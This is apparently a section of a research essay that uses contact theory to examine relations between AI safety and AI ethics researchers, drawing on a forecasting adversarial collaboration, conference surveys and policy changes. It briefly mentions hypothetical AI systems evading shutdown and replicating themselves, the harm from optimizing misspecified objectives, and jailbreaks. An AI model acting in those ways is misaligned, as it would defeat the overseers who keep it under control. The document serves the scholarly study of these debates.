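Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarised each other's views, then suggested questions whose answers might change their minds. Staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. They also ran an online forum, where they stepped in a few times when people became combative. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists.

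The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They spent much of this time reading and forecasting on their own, but even four hours of calls is more contact than most experiments in Lowe's review provided.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population or the world economy tiny for a million years.

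| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group became less worried. Six of its members lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six credited government and public responses to AI after the release of GPT-4, just before the project began. Only one gave a reason that might have come from the discussions, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how far similar people would have moved if they had just followed the news.

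Rosenberg and colleagues point out that the participants exchanged arguments but got little new evidence about what AI will do. It would therefore be unfair to call them stubborn. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently expect to become much more worried, because anyone who saw a 20% chance of later moving to 1% would already have to be at 0.2% or higher.

### Looking for the source of the gap

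The institute called a question a "crux" if its answer would change people's estimates. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them and longer ones on four. The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI systems could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory. METR is an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

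Even the answer to this question would resolve little of the disagreement. In one typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael, from the concerned group, put it at 22.9%. If METR found these abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, so the gap would widen from 22.7 points to about 30. If METR didn't find them, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would narrow to about 19. The pair's combined forecasts give a 22% chance that METR finds them, so the expected gap after learning the answer is a little under 22 points, about 1 point (5%) smaller than before.

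The question with a 2030 deadline that mattered most to each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would drop to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, but the median sceptic wouldn't move at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think that when someone participants trusted changed their mind, participants took it as a sign of good new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means people who could recite the other side's arguments still didn't trust its judgement.

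The groups also reasoned differently about the future. Sceptics thought many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought many things would have to go right for it to survive. For example, if extinction requires four things to go wrong, each with a 20% chance, the risk is 0.16%. If survival instead requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the risk of extinction is 27%. These probabilities are invented and neither looks extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the groups' real estimates.

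Much of the disagreement was about timing. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The concerned group saw a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a halving of the population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30% chance. But the concerned group put most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics put most of it later.

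### What has happened since

Most of the questions have a 2030 deadline, and the METR question can't resolve as "no" before the end of that year. The answers to some questions would hardly affect the participants' dispute, according to their own forecasts. One of these was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving at least one of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. The median sceptic gave this a 20% chance and the median concerned participant 10%.

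If the answer was yes, the median sceptic expected to be at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, the same medians the two groups had at the end of the project. But such predictions may not be reliable. Concerned participants often said that particular AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet some lowered their estimates during the project because politicians had started to take notice.

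A journal version of the study, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't appear to have surveyed the 22 participants again, but it has checked forecasts from the earlier tournament. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Neither side can therefore cite a better short-term record as a reason to trust its forecasts for 2100.

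*What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the institute's plan to use later results to test whether people who forecast well five to eight years ahead hold different views on long-term risks. The institute also runs a newer panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked the panel to revisit a question from the summer of 2025. Repeating the question shows how opinions change over time, but it doesn't test what happens when opponents work together.

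### Contact without a measure of attitudes

The project met most of Allport's conditions fairly well. Participants shared a goal they could fail to reach, finding good cruxes, and they cooperated on it in their calls. The institute supported the work with pay and moderators. But task dependency was low, because everyone submitted their own forecasts.

Equal status is more doubtful. The groups were the same size and everyone's forecasts counted, but the sceptics had to study the case for concern, and there is no sign that the concerned group had a matching reading list. The foundation that recommended concerned participants also funded the study, and its researchers would help judge how some questions resolved. Like the Muslim workers in Ghosh's bakery, the sceptics seem to have done more of the adapting, or at least more of the reading.

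At the end, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists matched well. This is decent evidence that the groups understood each other, though the researchers judged the match themselves and had no earlier test to compare it with. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right.

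The evidence on respect is thinner. Seven of the 11 sceptics said they were satisfied with the other group and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied and three dissatisfied. The institute asked only once, so these answers can't show whether contact had improved anyone's opinion. It also didn't ask whether participants felt understood by the other group. When asked for the other side's best arguments, one sceptic wrote of the sceptics' own "smug dismissiveness". This may have been a joke, but it suggests some awareness of how the sceptics came across.

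### Sceptical forecasters and AI ethics researchers

The sceptics in this study were mostly generalists with expertise in prediction. They were not AI ethics researchers, and it would be a mistake to treat them as stand-ins. The study asked them about extinction and collapse, whereas AI already causes harms such as the racial and gender biases that Matthews (2024) mentions in Vox. Many of the sceptics also considered themselves worried about AI. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

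Some ethics researchers share the sceptics' distrust of long theoretical arguments and of probabilities without data. But a superforecaster loses no funding or public attention if the field of AI safety grows, so the forecasters had less reason to resent each other than safety and ethics researchers do. An ethics researcher might also refuse to estimate the chance of extinction, arguing that doing so already accepts the other side's view of what matters.

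The study is an easier case than a mixed team because its participants had fewer grievances against each other. But it is also harder, because the institute chose them for disagreeing strongly about a single number, and many pairs of safety and ethics researchers would start closer together.

### When scientific rivals run an experiment

Scientists who disagree can sometimes produce evidence together, whereas the forecasters could only wait for it. In an adversarial collaboration, rivals agree in advance on a study that tests their competing predictions. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. Most reported little or no personal conflict, and 27 said they would do it again, though nine of those had reservations.

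About 34% said they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and the rest said it was complicated. No one said the results fitted their opponent's view better than their own, and five complained that their opponent hadn't changed their views enough. These scholars had all completed or nearly completed a project, and people whose collaborations collapsed would presumably report worse experiences. Tetlock advocates the method and co-authored the forecasting study.

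The best-known recent example tested two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene advocates, holds that people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory ties consciousness to how far the parts of a system form a single whole. Supporters of both theories joined neutral researchers in the Cogitate Consortium to design an experiment and register their predictions. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the results.

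The researchers showed images to 256 people and recorded their brain activity. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as an image was visible, but the researchers found no lasting synchrony. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity towards the front of the brain when the image disappeared, and this was mostly missing. Other predictions did better, but idw's press release *Rethinking Consciousness* (2025) states that the results challenged core assumptions of both theories. Dehaene and Tononi both co-wrote the paper, so they at least agreed on what the experiment had found.

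The wider field was less harmonious. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* describes 2023, when the consortium announced its first results, as a low point in an often acrimonious debate. That September, more than 100 researchers signed a public letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience. They objected partly to news coverage that had presented it as a leading theory with experimental support. The joint experiment may have helped provoke the letter by giving the theory a respectability that others thought it hadn't earned. A mixed AI team could have the same problem if critics in either field saw its first joint report as a colleague lending credibility to the other side.

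### Facts and values

An experiment like Cogitate's works when both sides can say beforehand what each result would mean. Safety and ethics researchers could do this for some questions, such as whether a test of dangerous abilities predicts what a model does in real use. The forecasters found no near-term question that would settle much of their disagreement about the chance of catastrophe by 2100. Even in ideal conditions, a mixed team that argued about it for a year should expect to understand the disagreement better but still disagree about most of it.

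Some evidence suggests that differences in values explain less of the disagreement than they seem to. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analysed arguments by leading proponents and critics of AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, and traced their disagreements mainly to different predictions and different ideas about cause and effect. But podcast guests may not represent the two research communities. The forecasting study can't show how much values matter either, because participants estimated how likely a catastrophe was and weren't asked how much society should sacrifice to prevent one.

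Two researchers could agree that the risk is 1% and still disagree about whether to spend next year's budget on it or on discrimination in hiring software. No forecast or experiment can settle that choice, though contact might help each to see the other's priority as sincere. They could also disagree widely about the risk and support the same policy. One sceptic in the forecasting study argued that governments should respond to a 1% chance of AI killing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

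## Safety and ethics groups measured against the four conditions

The forecasters and neuroscientists were at best distant substitutes for the members of a mixed AI team. Safety and ethics researchers already meet at conferences and workshops, work together on company projects and co-author papers. Nobody seems to have measured how this contact changes their opinions of each other, but published accounts allow a rough check of which of Allport's conditions it satisfies.

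### A conference for both fields

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both fields in its name. Its second annual conference ran from 24 to 26 February 2026 at UNESCO House in Paris (Werner 2026, *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26*). Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* put attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. The Proceedings of IASEAI Conference list 58 items, including a method for protecting privacy in language models and a study of which tasks people want robots to take over, neither of which obviously belongs to safety or ethics.

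In *Studying People to Study AI*, released in August 2026, Jessica Bo and five colleagues asked why safety and ethics researchers so rarely collect data from people. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17, recruiting mainly among the conference's attendees. Some of the answers were about how the two fields get along.

The survey grouped respondents by primary area rather than into safety and ethics. Of the 93 respondents, 32 chose technical, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative (philosophy and ethical theory). The technical category includes alignment and interpretability, but it would also include a mathematician who writes proofs about fairness. Governance would include both lawyers who worry about extinction and lawyers who worry about discrimination. Most respondents (77) identified with more than one area.

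Technical researchers collaborated across areas the least, and clearly less than both sociotechnical and governance researchers (adjusted p = 0.001 for each comparison). Bo and colleagues write that technical researchers collaborate less than every other group, but their tests left out the ten normative researchers. They see the result as a sign that safety researchers keep to themselves. This is plausible because most safety research is technical. But a computer scientist who audits hiring software and never talks to a sociologist would contribute to the same result.

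Interviewees liked having a joint conference but felt that it still reflected safety more than ethics. A governance researcher with over ten years' experience said that "the safety groups have money and presence". A sociotechnical researcher said that the opportunities to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year", and Bo and colleagues describe those opportunities as superficial. These are the opinions of two people, neither of them from the technical group, and a safety researcher at the Paris conference might have had the opposite complaint. But people who attend a joint conference and then volunteer for an interview about working across disciplines are probably better disposed to the other field than most of their colleagues, so if they found the contact superficial, less willing researchers probably would too.

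### A workshop at Stanford

Stanford University hosted a much smaller meeting on 16 and 17 November 2023, eight months after the pause letter. According to *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024), the meeting brought together safety researchers and people who work on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. It included a dozen presentations, most followed by discussion. Speakers came from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

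The participants were not a cross-section of the two fields. In its announcement, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, Stanford HAI said it would gather leading practitioners of an approach that treats AI as part of a wider social system. A safety researcher who takes that approach already accepts much of what ethics researchers want safety researchers to concede.

The opening talk was an odd way to start a meeting of equals. Shazeda Ahmed, whose ethnography of AI safety found a close-knit community with its own jargon, described that community to an audience that included some of its members. No talk in Valenzuela and Harding's account examined the ethics community similarly. Ahmed was not hostile, and suggested that ethics researchers could learn from how well safety researchers organise. Still, safety researchers could become wary, as staff at the Cornell nanotechnology facility did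 when Viseu presented observations of them.

The workshop did have one advantage over most contact experiments, because its participants expected to meet again. The organizers were already planning more events, according to *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

### Two joint projects

One of the company projects presented at Stanford applied a safety technique to an ethics question. Anthropic trains its models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles. A language model uses them to rank possible answers, and the company trains its AI system on those rankings. Anthropic's researchers had written the earlier constitutions. For this project, they and the Collective Intelligence Project, an outside organization, asked about 1,000 people, chosen to represent the US population, to vote on rules and propose new ones.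 They kept the rules with enough agreement, then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on the company's. The two models performed equally well, and the public's model showed slightly less social bias on a standard test.

Valenzuela and Harding do not indicate whether the members of this team considered themselves safety or ethics researchers. The project is a good example of combining ideas from the two fields, but it is less clear whether it involved contact between their members.

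Bo and colleagues' own paper is a clearer case, because all six authors study responsible AI, the safety of systems or how people interact with AI, and three also take part in technical AI safety. The table compares these two projects with the two events. The entries are judgements based on published accounts, since nobody asked participants whether the conditions held.

| Setting | Equal status | Common goal | Cooperation | Support from authorities |
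|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris conference, 2026 | Doubtful | Unmet | Mostly unmet | Met |
| Stanford workshop, 2023 | Unknown | Unmet | Mostly unmet | Met |
| Anthropic's public constitution | Unknown | Met | Probably met | Met |
| Bo and colleagues' paper | Unknown | Met | Met | Probably met |

Authorities are willing to support all of these activities. Common goals and cooperation appear only where people had to produce something together, and no setting clearly provides equal status.

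### Who has the money

Complaints about status usually begin with funding. In 2023, Lazar and Nelson wrote in *Science* that the major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that handled harm from existing systems. They also noted that the British government had just put £100 million into a new taskforce on large AI models. Stanford's ethics centre described a "glut of funding commitments" to AI safety from companies and governments.

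These accounts are a few years old and don't compare the two fields' total budgets. Some safety researchers dispute that there is an imbalance, and recent totals that would settle the dispute are hard to find. "Trust and safety" is also a poor proxy for ethics research, because those teams mostly moderate content and handle abuse.

In the only relevant question in the 2026 survey, Bo and colleagues asked respondents how badly a lack of funding had held back their research with human participants, on a scale from 0 to 4. Technical researchers averaged 2.1 and sociotechnical researchers 2.2, and the differences between areas were not statistically significant. However, the question covered only one kind of research, and the fields don't depend on it equally. One interviewee had to abandon an experiment on people that would have cost $300,000, while another estimated that a computational paper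 costs less than $1,000. At those prices, a grant that pays for one such experiment could pay for hundreds of computational papers. Two groups on a mixed team can therefore have equal budgets but produce very different amounts of research.

### Who chooses the question

Money also affects who decides what to study. Bo and colleagues point to grant programmes such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, and argue that a call for proposals on technical topics discourages researchers from writing proposals on other topics. An ethics researcher can still apply, but has to present the work as a contribution to alignment.

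The same thing happens within research groups. One doctoral student told the interviewers that their supervisor only wanted to improve benchmark scores and build human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. This student belongs to the group but has little say over its agenda, and would have to keep hiding part of the work to avoid conflict.

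At Stanford, the audience raised a similar objection to a Google DeepMind project called STELA. Its researchers held focus groups with women, African Americans, Southeast Asian Americans and Latino people, and used the discussions to write rules for a language model. The rules differed in important ways from those that developers had written, and participants said the process made them feel empowered. But the participants did not write the rules themselves, and audience members also questioned whether an AI company should run such a process at all.

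In their Mexican experiment, Greene and colleagues counted partners as equal when both partners' answers were used. By that standard, STELA's participants had some status, because their views changed the rules. But they had no say in which model the rules would govern or whether the company would adopt them. Ethics researchers on a company's mixed team could easily be in the same position.

### Who can stop a release

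Release decisions matter most for equal status, but there is the least evidence about them. Companies' published frameworks require them to act on certain dangers, and *Whose Safety?* found that discrimination is mostly not among them. At a company with such a framework, evidence that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would trigger a formal process, while evidence that it rejects qualified job applicants because of their names might lead only to a discussion.

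This inequality is between kinds of evidence, not kinds of people. An ethics researcher who discovered the weapons problem could trigger the process just as anyone else could. But people tend to find what they look for, so most of the findings that can delay a release will come from the safety side. Nvidia's framework, which has an ethics committee that handles unlawful discrimination at scale, shows that a company can give both kinds of finding a formal route.

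It is unknown how often safety or ethics researchers have delayed a model. Companies rarely publish the arguments that precede a release, and a written framework may not accurately show who wins them.

### Agreement about which risks matter

The safety and ethics fields agree more on goals than their quarrel suggests. Bo and colleagues asked respondents to rate the risk, meaning likelihood multiplied by severity, of four scenarios. Two, AI coding assistants that erode programmers' skills and the decline of minority languages, were meant to be low-risk. The high-risk ones were biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction through misaligned AI. Respondents broadly agreed with this classification, and their risk ratings did not differ significantly between disciplines.

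Governance researchers were somewhat more inclined than technical or sociotechnical researchers to think that the harms had already begun. Across all disciplines, the average rating on this question was 3.07 on a five-point scale for biased decisions and 1.26 for extinction.

The survey included so few people in each discipline that it could have missed a moderate difference in the risk ratings. More importantly, the disciplines do not correspond to the two camps. If technical researchers include both people who fear extinction and people who find that fear absurd, their average rating could match the sociotechnical average even though the camps remain far apart.

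Interviewees also saw common ground. One normative researcher said of the two communities that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same". Bo and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is access to knowledge and people. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* similarly finds significant overlap in the outcomes each group wants from AI, even though differences over priorities and solutions have led to conflict.

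Almost everybody wants AI to benefit people, but that aim is too vague to count as a common goal in Allport's sense. The Paris conference did not give its participants a more specific one, because they could all have been satisfied without agreeing on anything.

### An argument that serves both fields

The Stanford workshop produced a better candidate for a common goal, based on a mathematical result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. Safety researchers use the result to explain why a powerful system with a slightly wrong objective could do great harm. Suppose a person cares about several independent things, but the system's objective includes only some of them because the others are hard to measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under mild assumptions, a system that keeps optimizing its objective will eventually produce results that are arbitrarily bad for the person.

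When two goals compete for resources, a system that optimizes only one will take resources from the other. For example, a video site can put effort into keeping people watching or into keeping its videos accurate. If its objective counts only viewing time, shifting effort away from accuracy always raises the score, so the system keeps shifting it until none is left for accuracy.

Hadfield-Menell then pointed out that the mathematics stays the same if several people each care about one thing. If the designers leave one person's concern out of the objective, that person ends up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits, because the system takes resources from whatever it doesn't count. Ethics researchers have argued something close to this about marginalised groups, and here it follows from a standard argument for worrying about loss of control.

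Audience members questioned how well the result applies to real systems. Things people care about are often connected. For example, if viewers leave a site that misleads them, a system optimized for viewing time has some incentive to protect accuracy. The result also doesn't settle whether exclusion or loss of control deserves more funding. But it gives safety and ethics researchers a shared question they could work on, how to find out what an objective leaves out before the system exploits the omission.

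Safety and ethics papers that engage with both fields also share doubts about what tests of AI systems can establish. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for themes in 163 such papers, and this was the most common, appearing in 75% of the ethics papers and 76% of the safety papers. A model coded the themes without an independent human check, and these papers are an unusual 5% of the literature, so the near-identical figures don't describe the fields in general.

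Safety and ethics groups can share concerns and still have conflicting goals. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research showing that methods for making language models less toxic can also bias them against marginalised groups. For instance, a filter may block ordinary conversation about being gay because the same words appear in insults. A safety team rewarded for less toxic output and an ethics team rewarded for less bias would be opponents, whereas a single team that had to reduce both problems would have a common goal.

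### Is attention zero-sum?

Many ethics researchers believe that they and safety researchers are already opponents, because every headline about extinction takes attention from people AI is harming now. MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks, reports that Virginia Dignum warned at an evaluation workshop that too much focus on future harm might detract from attention to bias and fairness.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, they randomly assigned people to read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which still worried them more.

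So ordinary readers seem able to worry about two things at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats this result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument, but notes that the result doesn't show how institutions set agendas, spend money and choose which experts to consult. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

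This limitation is serious because the experiments could not detect the displacement that ethics researchers complain about most. Hoes and Gilardi gave participants a headline about catastrophe. In a newspaper, that headline might have replaced one about biased policing, which readers would then never have seen. A minister's time and a foundation's annual budget are even more obviously limited than space on a front page. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define the divide between the fields as a struggle over scarce resources, including public awareness and funding.

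Whether safety gains at the expense of ethics probably depends on the resource. Public concern is not zero-sum, at least over the few minutes an experiment lasts, but a fixed research budget is by definition. Even so, the money that governments and companies put into safety might never have gone to ethics research otherwise. For contact theory, what the groups believe about this matters as much as who is right. An ethics researcher who thinks that safety succeeds at the expense of ethics has a reason to hope that a safety colleague's project fails. Lowe's cricket leagues suggest that contact between people in that position does little good. An employer can at least avoid making the belief true by giving the two groups a common budget.

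### Shared tasks and parallel tasks

Compartmentalized coexistence, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe it, includes not only papers but also conferences where researchers from the two fields sit on separate panels, forums where each side states its priorities and nobody asks difficult questions, and collaborations that amount to "you handle fairness, we handle alignment". They see some merit in this, since it lets people form broad coalitions without first resolving their differences, but it is a weak form of intergroup contact.

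The Paris conference had some of these features. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on AI, human values and social norms, with presentations on an index of human rights, an index of democratic values and trends in governance. These subjects are all closer to ethics than to technical safety. We can't tell from one panel how the rest of the programme worked, and most of the audience may have been safety researchers. But even a mixed audience can listen to a panel without cooperating.

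The Stanford workshop did better, because participants criticised each other's work in detail. Nathan Lambert, a specialist in training language models, questioned the assumptions behind reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of using people's ratings to train a model. These include the assumptions that people's preferences are stable and that it makes sense to add up different users' preferences. Many participants agreed that the method comes too late in a model's development. But the participants didn't depend on each other to finish any work.

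Bo and colleagues did depend on each other when they analysed their interviews. The first author drafted a codebook, a set of categories for sorting what people had said. Two others independently applied and refined it, and the whole team had to agree on the final themes. One person's change to a category would mean more work for the rest, as on Ghosh's conveyor belt. But all six already believed in research with human subjects and had experience of it. Task dependency is easier to sustain among people who agree on the method, so the paper gives little evidence of how a safety researcher who distrusts interviews would have fared.

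The survey gives some idea of where such a sceptic and a sociotechnical colleague might agree. Respondents rated how useful different methods would be for each of the four scenarios, and Bo and colleagues calculated how much more useful people found methods involving human subjects than methods without them, such as automated tests. Their model implies the following preferences, in points on a five-point scale:

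| Type of harm | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, already happening | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| High risk, in the future | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Low risk, in the future | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers valued human subjects less than sociotechnical researchers did, but still preferred them for studying serious harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions. A joint study of such harms would start with some agreement on methods. For extinction, technical researchers had almost no preference, and it is hard to see how anyone would run a realistic trial.

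Cooperation can also be faked. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add human subjects to a study for appearances, without the care needed to learn anything from them. A mixed team could treat its ethics members the same way, by asking them to approve a finished evaluation so the company can say they were involved.

### Governments

Public bodies that support AI research have moved away from ethics since 2025. The British taskforce that received £100 million became the AI Safety Institute in late 2023. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons and cyberattacks. It would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which is one of the ethics field's central subjects.

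The United States made a similar change. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered both the safety of AI systems and algorithmic discrimination (summarised in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). At the Stanford workshop two weeks later, Seth Lazar, one of the organizers, suggested the order could help with the problem of factions. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

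Technical safety research kept more official support than fairness research did. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the Trump administration's policy, lists interpretability, evaluations, national security and protection against biological threats among the policy's priorities. The plan also called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the government's voluntary guidelines on managing AI risk.

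These changes do not forbid safety and ethics researchers from working together. Allport's condition concerns support for contact between the groups, and a government can drop one group's subject without taking a view on whom that group should work with. The changes probably damage equal status more than they damage support for contact. An ethics researcher who joins a project at a public institute may now have to justify both the subject and the method, while a safety colleague has to justify only the method.

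### The White House accord

*AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The companies later agreed to deadlines, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Each has until 31 December 2026 to form an internal team to monitor model safety and to hire an external auditor. By the end of January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

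The commitment refers only to "model safety", so it is unclear whether the new teams will do any ethics work. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) mentions independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining unintended access to other systems. Both are compatible with a team of only security engineers. Wheeler (2026) complains in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

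A company could use the same freedom to include discrimination in its definition of safety and hire ethics researchers to look for it. Nvidia, one of the signatories, already has a framework that would justify this. But the administration has shown no interest in discrimination, and companies facing a year-end deadline will probably fill their teams mostly with people they already employ for safety work.

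### Universities and professional custom

For most researchers, a supervisor's opinion matters more than a president's. Several of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had mentors or institutions that discouraged research with human subjects or saw no value in it. Others found that their universities made it easier to work across disciplines. Authority support therefore varies between laboratories, and junior researchers depend on it most because they are the least able to ignore a disapproving supervisor.

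Custom also separates the fields. Interviewees said that some technical communities attach little prestige to empirical work with people, and one technical researcher suspected that safety researchers are prejudiced against research from traditional academia. There is distrust in the other direction too. A governance researcher at a non-profit organization thought it "very problematic" that people trust AI companies' research because those companies employ the best scientists. Even if a mixed team published good work, each member's peers could discount the other field's contribution.

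### A possible faultline

Differences in field, employer and gender could combine to form a faultline in a mixed team. Bristow and colleagues recorded the complaint that white men from elite institutions set the priorities of AI safety, so evidently many ethics researchers believe such a faultline exists, though the evidence for it is patchy.

Discipline is the most likely component. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh write that both fields are interdisciplinary but draw on different disciplines in different proportions. They leave it to future studies to determine how much of the tension this explains. Bo and colleagues report figures on discipline only for the two fields combined, and those figures also reflect who attended one conference and whom they sought out afterwards.

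Safety and ethics researchers may also have different kinds of employers. Valenzuela and Harding note that AI companies and non-profit organizations funded by effective altruists produce much of the research on AI safety, increasingly with academic partners. If ethics researchers more often work at universities, a disagreement about AI risk could also become a disagreement between people with company salaries and people without them. Members of a team within one company would not have that difference, but they could differ in seniority and pay.

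Recent figures comparing gender in the two fields are hard to find. Bo and colleagues' demographic tables cover region, education, sector, role and experience, but not gender. One of their interviewees connected gender to her choice of method. She wanted recognition as a theorist and avoided human studies because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". Her remark suggests that some people regard technical theory as men's work and research with people as women's work, and that this affects who does which, though one remark can't establish how many women work in either field.

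An invented example shows how much the missing figures might matter. If women made up 20% of safety researchers and 50% of ethics researchers, and a company formed teams by picking three people at random from each field, all the safety researchers would be of one sex and all the ethics researchers of the other in 6.5% of teams. If women made up 35% of both fields, the figure would be 2.4%. It would be much more common for most of the safety researchers to be of one sex and most of the ethics researchers of the other, which would happen in 50% of teams in the first case and 40% in the second.

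In a team of six, gender often lines up with field by chance, even if both fields have the same share of women. A company can find out whether its own team has a faultline by looking at the list of members, but not from national statistics.

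## Proposals for mixed teams and their predicted effects

Researchers who want safety and ethics to work together have proposed measures ranging from joint doctorates to joint positions on policy. Nobody seems to have tested these proposals on the two fields, so any prediction of their effects is an inference from experiments on soldiers, factory workers, students and others. Most of the proposals aim to improve research or policy, and friendlier relations would be a side effect.

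### Shared benchmarks

Roytburg and Miller observe that safety researchers attack models to provoke catastrophic failures, while ethics researchers audit them for bias. They propose benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) that test for both at once. For example, a benchmark could require a model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its restrictions, while treating different groups of users fairly.

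Suppose a strict filter stops 95% of jailbreaks but wrongly refuses 12% of harmless questions in one dialect and 3% in another. A looser filter stops 85% of jailbreaks and wrongly refuses 4% of harmless questions in the first dialect and 3% in the second. If a benchmark requires a model to stop at least 90% of jailbreaks and allows a gap of at most 2 points between dialects, both filters fail and someone has to build a better one. The safety and ethics researchers who set these thresholds share a goal and depend on each other, because tightening one threshold makes the other harder to meet. They have equal status only if both groups must approve the thresholds.

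The bakery experiment suggests that such a group would work slowly at first and get on better later. But most researchers would only download the finished benchmark. They would share a standard without having any contact with researchers in the other field, so contact theory gives no reason to expect their opinion of that field to change. The benchmark could still improve their research by revealing trade-offs that separate tests miss.

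### Joint authorship

Roytburg and Miller also want conferences to create tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical and social scientists to write papers together. Mixed panels would review these papers. They note that even the IASEAI conference tends to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks in its calls for papers.

This rule would give teams an authority's support and a common goal, getting their paper accepted. The panels would bring the fields closer to equal status by giving both a say in what gets published. However, the categories "technical and social scientists" don't match the division between safety and ethics researchers. An engineer and a political scientist who both fear losing control of AI would satisfy the rule, while a safety researcher and a computer scientist who studies fairness would not, even though the fields lack contact of the second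 kind.

A rule requiring joint papers would almost certainly increase their number. Co-authors would probably like each other, but partly because they chose each other, and a sympathetic partner does little to change anyone's view of a whole field. Some authors would just add a name in the final week. The rule would also be hard on people without contacts. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, normative researchers rated a lack of collaborators as a barrier to studies with human participants at 2.1 out of 4, the highest of the four groups, though that group had only ten people. Organizers could help by matching some authors at random, which would bring together less likely pairs and allow a proper test of the idea.

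### Joint doctorates

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention joint PhD programmes as one way to train people who understand both fields, but leave open which kind of institution would work best. A doctorate lasts years, so students would have time to make friends, and they would start as equals, though their supervisors might not be. A student with one supervisor from each field could struggle if the two disagree about what counts as evidence or where to publish.

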